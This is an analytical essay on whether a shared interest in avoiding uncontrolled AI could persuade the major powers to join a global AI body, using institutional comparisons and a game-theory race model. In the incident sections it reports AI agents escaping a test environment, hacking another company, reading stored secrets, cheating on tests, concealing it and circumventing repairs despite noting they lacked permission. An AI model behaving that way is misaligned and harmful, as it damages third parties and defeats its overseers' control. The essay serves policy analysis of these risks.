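# Can a shared-interest argument persuade the US, China, the UK, the EU and India to join a global AI body?

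## What a global AI body would be and what joining it would cost

A global AI body is a permanent international organisation for AI that states join as members. Its advocates base much of their case on shared interest. They argue that if AI escaped human control, it would harm every country, including the one that built it, so every country has a reason to join. Whether that argument could persuade the United States, China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and India depends first on what they would be joining.

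The main proposal now before governments is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of the President of the Republic of Finland. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched this short appeal at the United Nations in New York on 21 September 2026. The leaders who signed it ask AI companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted testing. They also ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" with powers to set standards,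 enable verification (checking that parties are keeping an agreement) and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds, which are levels of ability fixed in advance, such as the ability to design a biological weapon.

The key word in the Call is "explore". As the Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out, the Call binds nobody, founds no agency, specifies no thresholds and creates no global testing regime. Governments would have to negotiate all of that. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, criticised this in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argued that a world agreement would take years while the companies carried on, and that the EU and the US government could already restrain them by enforcing existing European law and existing laws against hacking. He is probably right that enforcement would be quicker against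 American developers. But neither Brussels nor Washington can enforce its laws on a laboratory that works and sells only in China, which is a large part of why people want a global body.

### Frontier AI, loss of control and superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments took up the term at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. All five powers signed the resulting declaration, according to Pinsent Masons' *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety*. They accepted, in Computer Weekly's summary, that there were substantial risks from deliberate misuse and from unintended problems of control.

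Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Small cases have already occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. The Straits Times recounted in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* that OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and Meta revealed their models had also broken into other organisations during tests. The signatories of the Call had such episodes in mind when they wrote of systems "circumventing testing safeguards".

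Advocates of a global body fear a larger and lasting harm from AI. *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, in Business Standard, covers a statement in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies described one way it could happen. AI systems already write software and analyse experiments for the people who build the next generation of AI. If they came to do that work with little human help, each generation could speed up the next, and AI's abilities could grow faster than anyone's means of understanding or controlling them. How likely this is remains a matter of judgement. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 per cent for the chance that AI kills humanity by the end of the decade. Støre told the Norwegian news agency NTB, in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre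 til å ringe utlandet* (2026), that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. But since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" for AI in general. When the State Department speaks of the "superintelligence era", as it did about a supply-chain agreement described in UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration*, it is not necessarily predicting superintelligence in this sense.

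### Who signed the Call

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, the EU's executive. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission. The Finnish president's office also counted 22 leaders from 20 countries in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Press counts varied. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries besides the Commission, and *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) gives "more than 20".

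The 20 countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and India did not sign. The leaders of only eight of the EU's 27 member states signed, each for their own country, and France's was not among them. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggested that the absent countries might not object in principle and might prefer to write their own text.

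That guess looks right for France. On 9 November the Élysée published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which is separate from the Call for Control. Six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten AI companies backed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not back it.

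The Call for Control has remained open for endorsement, but the Finnish president's published list, last changed on launch day, has only the original 22 names. Britain is not on the list, but it has moved closer to Norway, which helped write the Call. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* of 12 November, Britain's AI minister and his Norwegian counterpart committed to explore collaboration in several areas, including sharing best practices on AI testing and closer dialogue on international AI governance.

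### Five kinds of body and their price

Whether a state would join a global AI body depends on the terms. Members would have to contribute money, reveal some information they now keep secret and accept limits on what they may do. Existing organisations give a fair idea of how much of each a new body might require.

#### A scientific panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research for its 195 member governments, so they don't have to share secrets. Volunteers write its reports, and its budget is roughly ten million Swiss francs a year. It doesn't recommend policies. Members give up only a little deniability. They jointly approve the summary of each report line by line, which makes it hard for them to dispute the findings later.

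The UN already has a counterpart for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. It released its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the risks from loss of human control, on the day of the Call. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed both the brief and the Call and encouraged experts from the leading AI laboratories to engage with the panel (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). He cannot require them to, and the panel cannot demand to see an unreleased model, so it relies on what companies choose to tell it about the most advanced systems. Countries therefore give up little by joining, but the panel is limited in what it can warn about.

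#### A forum for talks

Joining a forum mainly takes diplomats' time. The G20, a group of large economies, has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, and it works by consensus, so no member takes on a commitment it opposes. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to broker a global AI agreement there when Britain holds the presidency in 2027.

People use the word "forum" loosely, though. In June 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked G7 leaders for an "international forum" that would also establish accepted standards for testing and provide impartial analysis of risks, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). His proposal combines a forum, a standard-setter and a scientific panel.

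The Call's plan to convene states at capability thresholds would also require them to give up more than an ordinary forum does. States can meet after a model crosses a threshold only if somebody reports it. The state whose company built the model would have to let its rivals know how far the company had got, perhaps months before release. A government that regards AI as a military asset may find that hard to accept, even if nothing is decided at the meeting.

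#### A standard-setter with an incident registry

Aviation is the usual model for a global AI body. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes technical standards for aircraft, crews and airports for its 193 member states, on a budget of well over 100 million Canadian dollars a year. A member may depart from a standard but must notify ICAO of the difference. A country where an accident happens must investigate it and report the findings. ICAO cannot fine or ground an airline, but its members can put pressure on a country that falls below the minimum standard by turning away its aircraft.

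Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for much the same when he spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He proposed common standards for testing models for loss of control and misuse, and a system for reporting AI incidents that affect global security. He also wanted states to begin with narrow agreements that all of them could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons.

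The dues for such a body would be trivial compared with what states now spend on AI, but the reports could expose sensitive information. A frank account of how an agent got out of its test environment helps other developers fix the same weakness, but rivals could also learn from it what the agent can do and where its developer's defences are weak. Airlines risked less by reporting crashes, because crashes are public anyway and their causes are seldom state secrets. Standards would also limit governments' freedom of action, since each government would have to hold its own companies to them or admit that it does not.

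#### An inspectorate

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), A News reported. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material to the agency, and its inspectors check the declarations with visits, measurements, seals and cameras. The agency's board can report a violator to the Security Council. The agency's regular budget is more than €400 million a year, only part of which pays for inspections.

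The text Støre signed is milder than his comparison to the IAEA. An institution that can "enable verification" might only publish test methods and leave the checking to national institutes, whereas the IAEA sends its own inspectors. Some press accounts missed this difference. Stanciuc wrote that the new body would "verify compliance", and cash.ch wrote that it would carry out checks.

An AI inspectorate with real access would ask members to reveal far more secret information than ICAO does. Inspectors would want to see data centres, training records and possibly a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Weights are easier to steal than a reactor, because anyone who copies them has the model.

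The IAEA also shows how much access a powerful state may withhold. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States, China and the United Kingdom as nuclear-weapon states, and they allow inspections only at civilian sites they have volunteered. India never signed the treaty and accepts inspections only at listed facilities. So four of the five powers have never given the IAEA the access it expects from states such as Germany or Japan. An AI inspectorate with the same limits would fail in its purpose, because the systems it would most need to examine are in the United States and China.

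#### A body that limits or jointly runs development

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the common model for joint development. Its 25 member states together pay more than a billion Swiss francs a year, in shares based on national income. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, but members may still build their own accelerators. A "CERN for AI" would therefore restrain nobody unless its members also gave up their national projects. A body that imposed limits would look more like the Montreal Protocol, under which states phase out ozone-depleting chemicals on an agreed timetable.

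The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records one appeal for a halt to frontier AI. The laboratory employees asked only for an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research if that became necessary. Business Standard pointed out that their statement is not a call for a pause. The Call for Control does not include a request for a slowdown either.

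A state that joined this kind of body would give up the right to build a model it believes it could build, and would have to trust that its rivals had done the same. Membership dues don't measure that loss. The state would also have to reveal at least as much secret information as it would to an inspectorate, because a limit that nobody could check would benefit only the states that ignored it.

### Where the five powers stand

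A government can join one of these bodies and refuse another, so "would they join?" has no single answer. The choices made so far seem to depend as much on who convenes a body and who else is in it as on what it requires. Of the five kinds, the scientific panel requires the least of its members, but in February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes in the UN General Assembly against appointing its experts. In the week of the Call, however, American officials were discussing with China a channel for AI concerns. Britain and India did not sign the Call at its launch, but both signed the American-led supply-chain declaration. China has its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026.

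| Power | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Vote on the UN panel's experts, February 2026 | Call for Control, launch list | Paris Call, launch list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed | Voted against | Absent | Absent |
| China | Signed | Did not vote against | Absent | Absent |
| European Union | Signed | No member state voted against | Commission president and leaders of eight member states | Finland, France and the Netherlands only |
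| United Kingdom | Signed | Did not vote against | Absent | Absent |
| India | Signed | Did not vote against | Absent | Absent |

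## The claim that no country benefits from uncontrolled AI

Advocates of a global AI body often make their case in one sentence. *China is leading the world on AI governance*, a 2025 Nature editorial on the organisation that became WAICO, says, "Establishing such a body is in all countries' interests." *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that "no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Both claims are plausible, but neither is enough to persuade a country to join such a body.

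### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the shared-interest argument runs like this:

1. Uncontrolled AI would harm every country, including the one that built it.
2. No country can prevent this alone.
3. A common body would lower the danger.
4. For each country, that reduction in danger is worth more than the cost of joining.
5. The country's government believes all of this.

The first four premises give a country a reason to join. The fifth is needed to get from that reason to a decision, because governments act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. Most of the public debate concerns premise 1, but a government could fully accept that premise and still stay out.

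Premise 2 has good support. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief released in September by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, points out that AI failures can cross borders and that no single country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. In ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, a spokesperson for Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, said in almost the words of the premise that "no country can tackle them alone".

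This is truer of some countries than of others. Britain depends on what American companies show it, and the spokesperson was responding to a report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. The United States could do far more by itself, because most of the leading developers must obey its laws. But OpenAI forecast in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable as those that broke out of its tests. Some of those models will come from countries where American law doesn't apply.

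About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued for premise 3 in an open letter on 13 October. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they want an international body to oversee standards for containing AI systems that can hack, and to keep a registry of serious security incidents. They think voluntary promises by companies are not enough. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had told Reuters the previous Friday that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. Someone who agrees with her can take the danger seriously and still see no need for a new organisation.

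Rendall and colleagues concluded that if no state wants its rivals to lose control of AI, each has a reason to share what it learns about keeping AI under control. This is narrower than a case for joining a global body, since states can share such knowledge without one. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues were more cautious about an international agency, which they thought would face some of the obstacles that have long hindered plans for international control of atomic energy.

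Premise 4 concerns only the part of the danger that joining would remove. Suppose, for illustration, that a government puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent and thinks the body would lower it to 4 per cent if the country joined. How much of that one-point reduction the country actually gets depends on what its rivals do. Lowering the chance of losing everything by one point is easily worth the dues of a scientific panel, but it is much harder to say whether it is worth giving up the lead in a technology that the government expects to decide the next war. The answer on premise 4 therefore depends on which of the five kinds of body is proposed, because they require very different sacrifices.

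On premise 5, Andy Burnham comes close to accepting the full set of premises. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he described the world as approaching "a dangerous tipping point" and asked nations to agree urgently that humans must always keep control of AI. But he is asking the G20 for a "Manchester Compact", which would be an agreement on principles rather than a standing organisation. Donald Trump, who has dismissed the warnings, rejects the argument at its first step. Rendall and colleagues expected many policymakers to react this way, because nobody has any experience of superintelligence and it is easy to treat it as science fiction.

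### Four meanings of "uncontrolled"

Premise 1 sounds obvious partly because "uncontrolled" is vague. People use the word for AI beyond human control, AI that no law regulates, AI that criminals can obtain, and AI that a rival state controls, and the premise is not equally true of all four.

The claim is strongest for AI beyond human control, which the UN panel defines as AI that people can no longer count on being able to steer or halt. The extreme example is a superintelligence with a goal that nobody meant to give it. Rendall and colleagues stressed that such a system need not be hostile. It could harm people as a by-product, for instance by using up resources they need. Rendall and colleagues quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with engineers who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric scheme. Such a system would have no reason to spare the country it came from. But the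 claim also depends on the scale of the harm. OpenAI's agents were out of human control, in the panel's sense, for part of July, and they harmed companies rather than every country.

Unregulated AI differs from uncontrolled AI, because a model can be unregulated and still do exactly what its developer wants. Nature's example of a country without regulation was the United States, which had no national AI regulations, only a patchwork of state laws, and expected companies to police themselves. Since then, six large American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures with no formal enforcement. A country that doesn't regulate its companies may well attract investment and develop AI faster, while foreigners bear part of the harm. Premise 1 is therefore doubtful for the United States, the country whose membership would matter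 most.

In late November a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, the ministry that pays benefits, forced some of its services offline. Burnham said that AI tools had enabled the attack. The authorities had not established who was responsible, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. If he is right, the tools did what their users wanted, and the failure lay in letting those users have them. Criminals with better hacking tools threaten every country, so premise 1 mostly holds here too, though unevenly, because a government that shelters hackers on condition that they attack only foreigners may lose very little.

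The premise that no country benefits does not hold when a rival controls the AI. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, published in The Strategist by an Australian security think tank, warns that democracies must not let China export AI as successfully as it has exported 5G equipment and drones. If Beijing controls the AI it exports, as this warning implies, China would benefit. Fear of a rival's AI can also outweigh the fear of losing control. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, thought that officials who could not bear to fall behind might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control.

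The two sentences that open the argument show how easily different meanings of "uncontrolled AI" can be confused. Nature's editorial was mostly about inequality, crime, misinformation and systems that fail unpredictably, and it mentioned the destruction of humanity only as an argument made by some prominent researchers. Rendall and colleagues had superintelligence in mind. A reader who combines the editorial's phrase "in all countries' interests" with the danger described by Rendall and colleagues ends up with a stronger case than either source made.

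Politicians also mix the meanings of "uncontrolled". Burnham wants people to be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers to be open about risks, independent experts to check on them, and AI kept away from "bad actors". These measures address three separate problems, and a government might want one without the others. His office reasonably cited the attack on the ministry as a reason for better cyber defences at home, but the attack is not evidence that AI is escaping its makers' control.

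Chinese President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI "should not be a solo performance by any single country", Fortune (2026) reported. He also objected to states that place their own security above that of others. His complaint was about a rival country dominating AI. An American official could agree that nobody gains when AI escapes control and still hear Xi's remarks as a request to give up an advantage.

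The shared-interest argument misleads when it uses one meaning of "uncontrolled AI" to describe the harm and another to justify the remedy. Extinction would harm every country, but a rule that makes American companies publish more about their models would hurt some countries and help others. The advocate has to show that the rule makes extinction less likely, because otherwise the shared danger gives countries no reason to accept it.

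### The incidents of 2026

Until this year, the evidence that AI might escape control came largely from theory and laboratory tests. In July, it came from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, and the agents went beyond the test without a human directing the individual steps.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of the company's security monitoring tools. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been breached. OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents only on 20 July and told the public the next day.

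OpenAI concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to cheat by finding the answers to test questions, many of which none of the company's models had ever solved. The attempt did not improve their scores. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or services, but called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

The case supports premise 1 because the builder was among the victims. OpenAI gained no advantage from agents that it did not know were attacking somebody, and it had to delay some of its most advanced training while it dealt with the consequences. But the harm was modest, and people stopped it. Both companies are based in the United States, so the case is also weak evidence that such harm spreads between countries.

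OpenAI let in three outside investigators: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. They spent only six days in total on the company's premises, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators said it had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published by Planned Obsolescence, one of the three called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

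Anthropic and Meta have reported cases similar to OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts that, the day before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, it described another case, in which a model escaped its test environment and posted material on GitHub, a site for sharing code. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The problem therefore seems to come from the way the industry now trains and tests its agents, rather than from OpenAI's management.

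#### The UN panel's brief

The UN's scientific panel reached a similar view in September. Bengio, who co-chairs it, said that researchers had long expected loss of control to require three things together: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had now met "in a real system, not a laboratory". In its brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it stated that halting this incident was no assurance that people could control more capable agents.

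The panel showed that agents can acquire goals nobody assigned and act on them outside a test, and it explained how the same mechanisms could lead to worse outcomes. It did not show that the result would be a disaster for every country, which premise 1 requires. It also made no recommendations, so a government can endorse every finding in the brief without committing itself to a global body.

#### The AI Security Institute's letter

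The July incident involved existing models, but Britain's AI Security Institute was more worried about how people will build the next ones. Its directors set out this concern in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which Burnham made public on 30 November. They believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them, but said they were "highly uncertain". Burnham read this passage to a parliamentary committee, and The Straits Times reprinted it in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. The directors added that they had no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

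The letter draws on a three-year study of what frontier models can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards work, according to a summary by the business magazine Inc. Russia. The institute also examined data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. The companies' own figures point to a sharp rise in automation. In February, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on less than 1 per cent of the company's research tasks. By August the share was 26 per cent, with people supervising. At OpenAI, the average researcher's AI agents did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day's work at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet recorded a case of AI developing a new model entirely by itself.

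The institute argued that even partial automation can weaken control. Once AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies must hand the checking to other AI systems. A mistake that those systems miss can pass into the next generation of models, which will do still more of the work. Governments may learn of the problem late, because companies now use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some.

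De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged weaknesses in the case. Shortages of computing power and fresh training data might slow progress, as might the models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures also deserve a little suspicion because they are the companies' estimates of their own work, and a company courting investors has some reason to make its automation look impressive. Still, the change since February is so large that it would take a great deal of exaggeration to explain all of it.

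### Engineering failure or something worse

Some scientists accept all these facts but reject the alarm. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He has argued for years that making AI safe is ordinary engineering. In his analogy, nobody could have explained in 1930 how to make a jet engine safe, because none existed yet, and engineers later made them reliable by building and refining them. He also holds that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that machines will have one only if somebody builds it in.

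The record of July gives considerable support to the view that a company neglected its security and should now learn to fix it. OpenAI was testing models on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards. Its staff had noticed some of the odd behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what it meant. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* noted that the models were probably not acting out of malice. Even the UN panel described neglect of basic cybersecurity as the default interpretation of the incident.

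The panel's reply depends on a distinction between two kinds of failure, which Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quoted at length. A system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands the request, and a more capable system will make fewer of these mistakes. A system may also consistently pursue a goal that its users do not share, and more capability makes this problem worse because the system gets better at reaching that goal. The panel put the Hugging Face attack in the second class because the agents set out to cheat on a test and went to great lengths to conceal it.

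OpenAI's own account includes two facts that are awkward for the engineering view. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they probably did not have permission to attack Hugging Face, so they had not simply misunderstood their instructions. The agents also worked around repairs, which a jet engine does not do. OpenAI rebuilt the system they had misused, and by 8 July, within days of the first repairs, they had found new ways around its restrictions.

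LeCun's side replies that the goals came from training, which engineers chose and can change. OpenAI did find that training had rewarded some of the cheating. So the two camps agree about most of what went wrong but disagree about whether engineers can fix such problems fast enough as the systems improve. One summer's incidents can't settle that, but a record covering several years might, if companies had to report incidents honestly. That is one argument for the registry that the 400 scientists proposed, which would help to test premise 1 even for governments that doubt it.

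The political scientist James Fearon has raised another doubt, asking how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, we cannot now conceive of. Rendall and colleagues replied that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare is a real risk. Others suspect the companies of talking up their products before they sell shares to the public. Darren Jones, a former British minister, mentioned this charge of "marketing hype" in a letter quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, and said that governments must step in either way. The charge fits some of the predictions better than it fits the incidents, since it is hard to see what OpenAI stood to gain by announcing that it had failed to notice its own agents attacking another company.

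Expert opinion does not settle the matter. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 50 per cent chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey predates this year's incidents, and a power-seeking system need not be superintelligent or catastrophic. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whose estimate of the chance of human extinction alarmed several governments, also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", according to Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the British Parliament's upper house, describes the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control as highly uncertain.

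Premise 1 is a reasonable belief about superintelligence beyond human control, though nobody has demonstrated that such a thing will exist. The premise is conditional, so it could be true that an escaped superintelligence would ruin everyone even if the chance of one were tiny. The scientific dispute therefore matters mainly for premise 4. A government that thinks the chance is tiny will give up little to reduce it, while one that puts it at 10 per cent should be willing to give up a lot.

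LeCun's position supports some kinds of global body. Common standards and accident investigations of the kind ICAO requires helped engineers make jet travel safe, so someone who thinks AI safety is the same sort of problem has good reason to want a similar body for AI, but not one that limits how capable AI may become. A government that is unsure whether LeCun is right can defend joining a standard-setting body on either view.

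### Persuading, inducing and pressing

Persuading a government means changing its beliefs about the five premises. The AI Security Institute, for example, attempted this in its letter. Burnham quoted the letter to Parliament, announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, and remarked on how quickly the issue had grown since he took office in July. Evidence appears to have influenced him, though he had other reasons for wanting to lead on AI at the G20.

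An inducement, by contrast, is a benefit or penalty attached to membership, and it can work on a government that believes none of the argument's premises. When China announced WAICO, it also promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race*. A finance minister with no opinion about superintelligence could still want those places. WAICO's list of 29 founding members therefore does not show that the argument persuaded 29 governments. Some may fear loss of control, and others may want the training or good relations with Beijing.

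Penalties would put pressure on governments instead of persuading them. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, urged every country to shut AI companies out of its market if they could not meet basic safety requirements. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence. The exclusion would affect companies first, but if enough countries with large markets imposed it, the companies' home governments would have a commercial reason to help write the requirements, whatever they thought of the danger.

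A country's reason for joining matters most after it has joined. A government that fears losing control of AI wants inspections to find problems, including at its own companies, while one that joined for training places or to keep its companies' access to a market mainly wants to pass the inspection.

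## When a shared danger gives a state reason to hold back

Two governments can race to build superintelligence even when both believe the race may ruin them and both wish that nobody would race, because each controls only its own decision. A government that holds back lowers the danger for both countries, but it alone bears the disadvantages of doing so, and its rival may carry on and win. A shared interest in avoiding disaster therefore gives a state a reason to want everyone to hold back, but the state needs a further reason to hold back itself.

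Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show what that further reason would be.

### A race between two states

Suppose two evenly matched states can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. Winning the race is worth 100 and losing is worth 0. If both hold back, they share the benefits of slower development and get 50 each. A disaster is worth −400 to each state, whoever caused it. Nobody has measured these values, and they only illustrate which quantities matter and where a state's best choice changes.

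The chance of disaster is zero if both states hold back, q if one races and p if both race. A state that races alone wins unless disaster strikes, so its expected payoff (the average of the possible results, weighted by how likely each is) is 100(1 − q) − 400q. The state that holds back gets nothing if its rival wins safely and shares in the disaster otherwise, so it expects −400q. If both race, each has an even chance of winning if there is no disaster, so each expects 50(1 − p) − 400p.

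With p at 15 per cent, two values of q give very different games:

| What the two states do | Payoff to this state if q is 5% | Payoff to this state if q is 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 |
| It races alone | 75 | 40 |
| It holds back alone | −20 | −48 |
| Both race | −17.5 | −17.5 |

When q is 5 per cent, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields 75 instead of 50 if the rival holds back, and −17.5 instead of −20 if the rival races. So both states race even though they know the danger, and each gets −17.5, whereas each would get 50 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint.

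Free-riding undermines restraint here, because a state can enjoy the safety that others' restraint provides without holding back itself. When one state drops out of the race, the chance of disaster falls from 15 to 5 per cent for both. The state that keeps racing gets all of that extra safety and also wins the race.

When q is 12 per cent, a state no longer gains by free-riding, because its own recklessness puts it in too much danger. Racing against a restrained rival brings 40, less than the 50 from joint restraint. But holding back while the rival races brings −48, worse than the −17.5 from racing too. Each state therefore does best by matching the other, which makes this an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Joint restraint can last because neither state gains by breaking it alone, and so can a race, for the same reason. On these numbers, a state should hold back only if it is more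 than about 75 per cent sure that its rival will do the same.

The switch from one game to the other comes at q = 10 per cent, where racing alone is worth exactly 50. A worse disaster would lower that threshold. If the disaster were worth −900, the temptation to race against a restrained rival would vanish at 5 per cent. An advocate can therefore move a government towards restraint by convincing it either that a racer is more likely to lose control than it had assumed or that losing control would be worse.

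The chance of disaster when both race, p, matters too. With q at 12 per cent, restraint becomes the best choice whatever the rival does once p passes about 22 per cent, so a state would stop without a treaty. With q at 5 per cent, a rise in p from 15 to 16 per cent would lead a state to hold back against a rival that raced, but it would still race against one that held back. Each would then try to convince the other that it was going to race no matter what, as in the game of chicken.

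The type of game determines what a global body would have to do. In an assurance game, it mainly has to convince each member that the others are holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, this doesn't help and can do harm, because a state that is sure of its rival's restraint will take advantage of it. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) made a similar distinction in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. They thought shared norms, professional bodies and non-binding international standards could resolve much of the trouble caused by poor coordination, but that governments or international bodies would need to use explicit rewards and sanctions when states or companies gain by cutting corners. They expected such competition to be the more common problem, because civilian and military AI use nearly the same techniques and economic advances quickly become military ones.

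Countries that are not in the race can free-ride in a different way. A country without a frontier developer benefits from American and Chinese restraint whether or not it helps pay for inspectors, and staying out would barely raise the danger. Its own safety therefore gives it only a weak reason to join, even if it believes everything advocates say about superintelligence.

### When states compare themselves with their rivals

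So far we have assumed that each state cares only about its own payoff. Governments often also care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival. A general may prefer a small advance that the enemy lacks to a large one that both sides share.

Suppose each state subtracts half its rival's payoff from its own in every outcome without disaster. Winning is still worth 100, because the loser's original payoff is 0. Losing is now worth −50, and joint restraint is worth 25. A disaster is still worth −400, assuming a ruined state gains nothing from its rival's ruin. Racing alone now beats joint restraint when q is below 15 per cent, rather than below 10.

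The assurance game at 12 per cent therefore becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, even though AI is as dangerous as before and both governments may fully understand the danger. Racing alone yields 40, compared with 25 for joint restraint, and racing when the rival also races yields about −39, compared with −92 for holding back. If each government subtracted all of its rival's payoff, the game would not become an assurance game until q reached 20 per cent.

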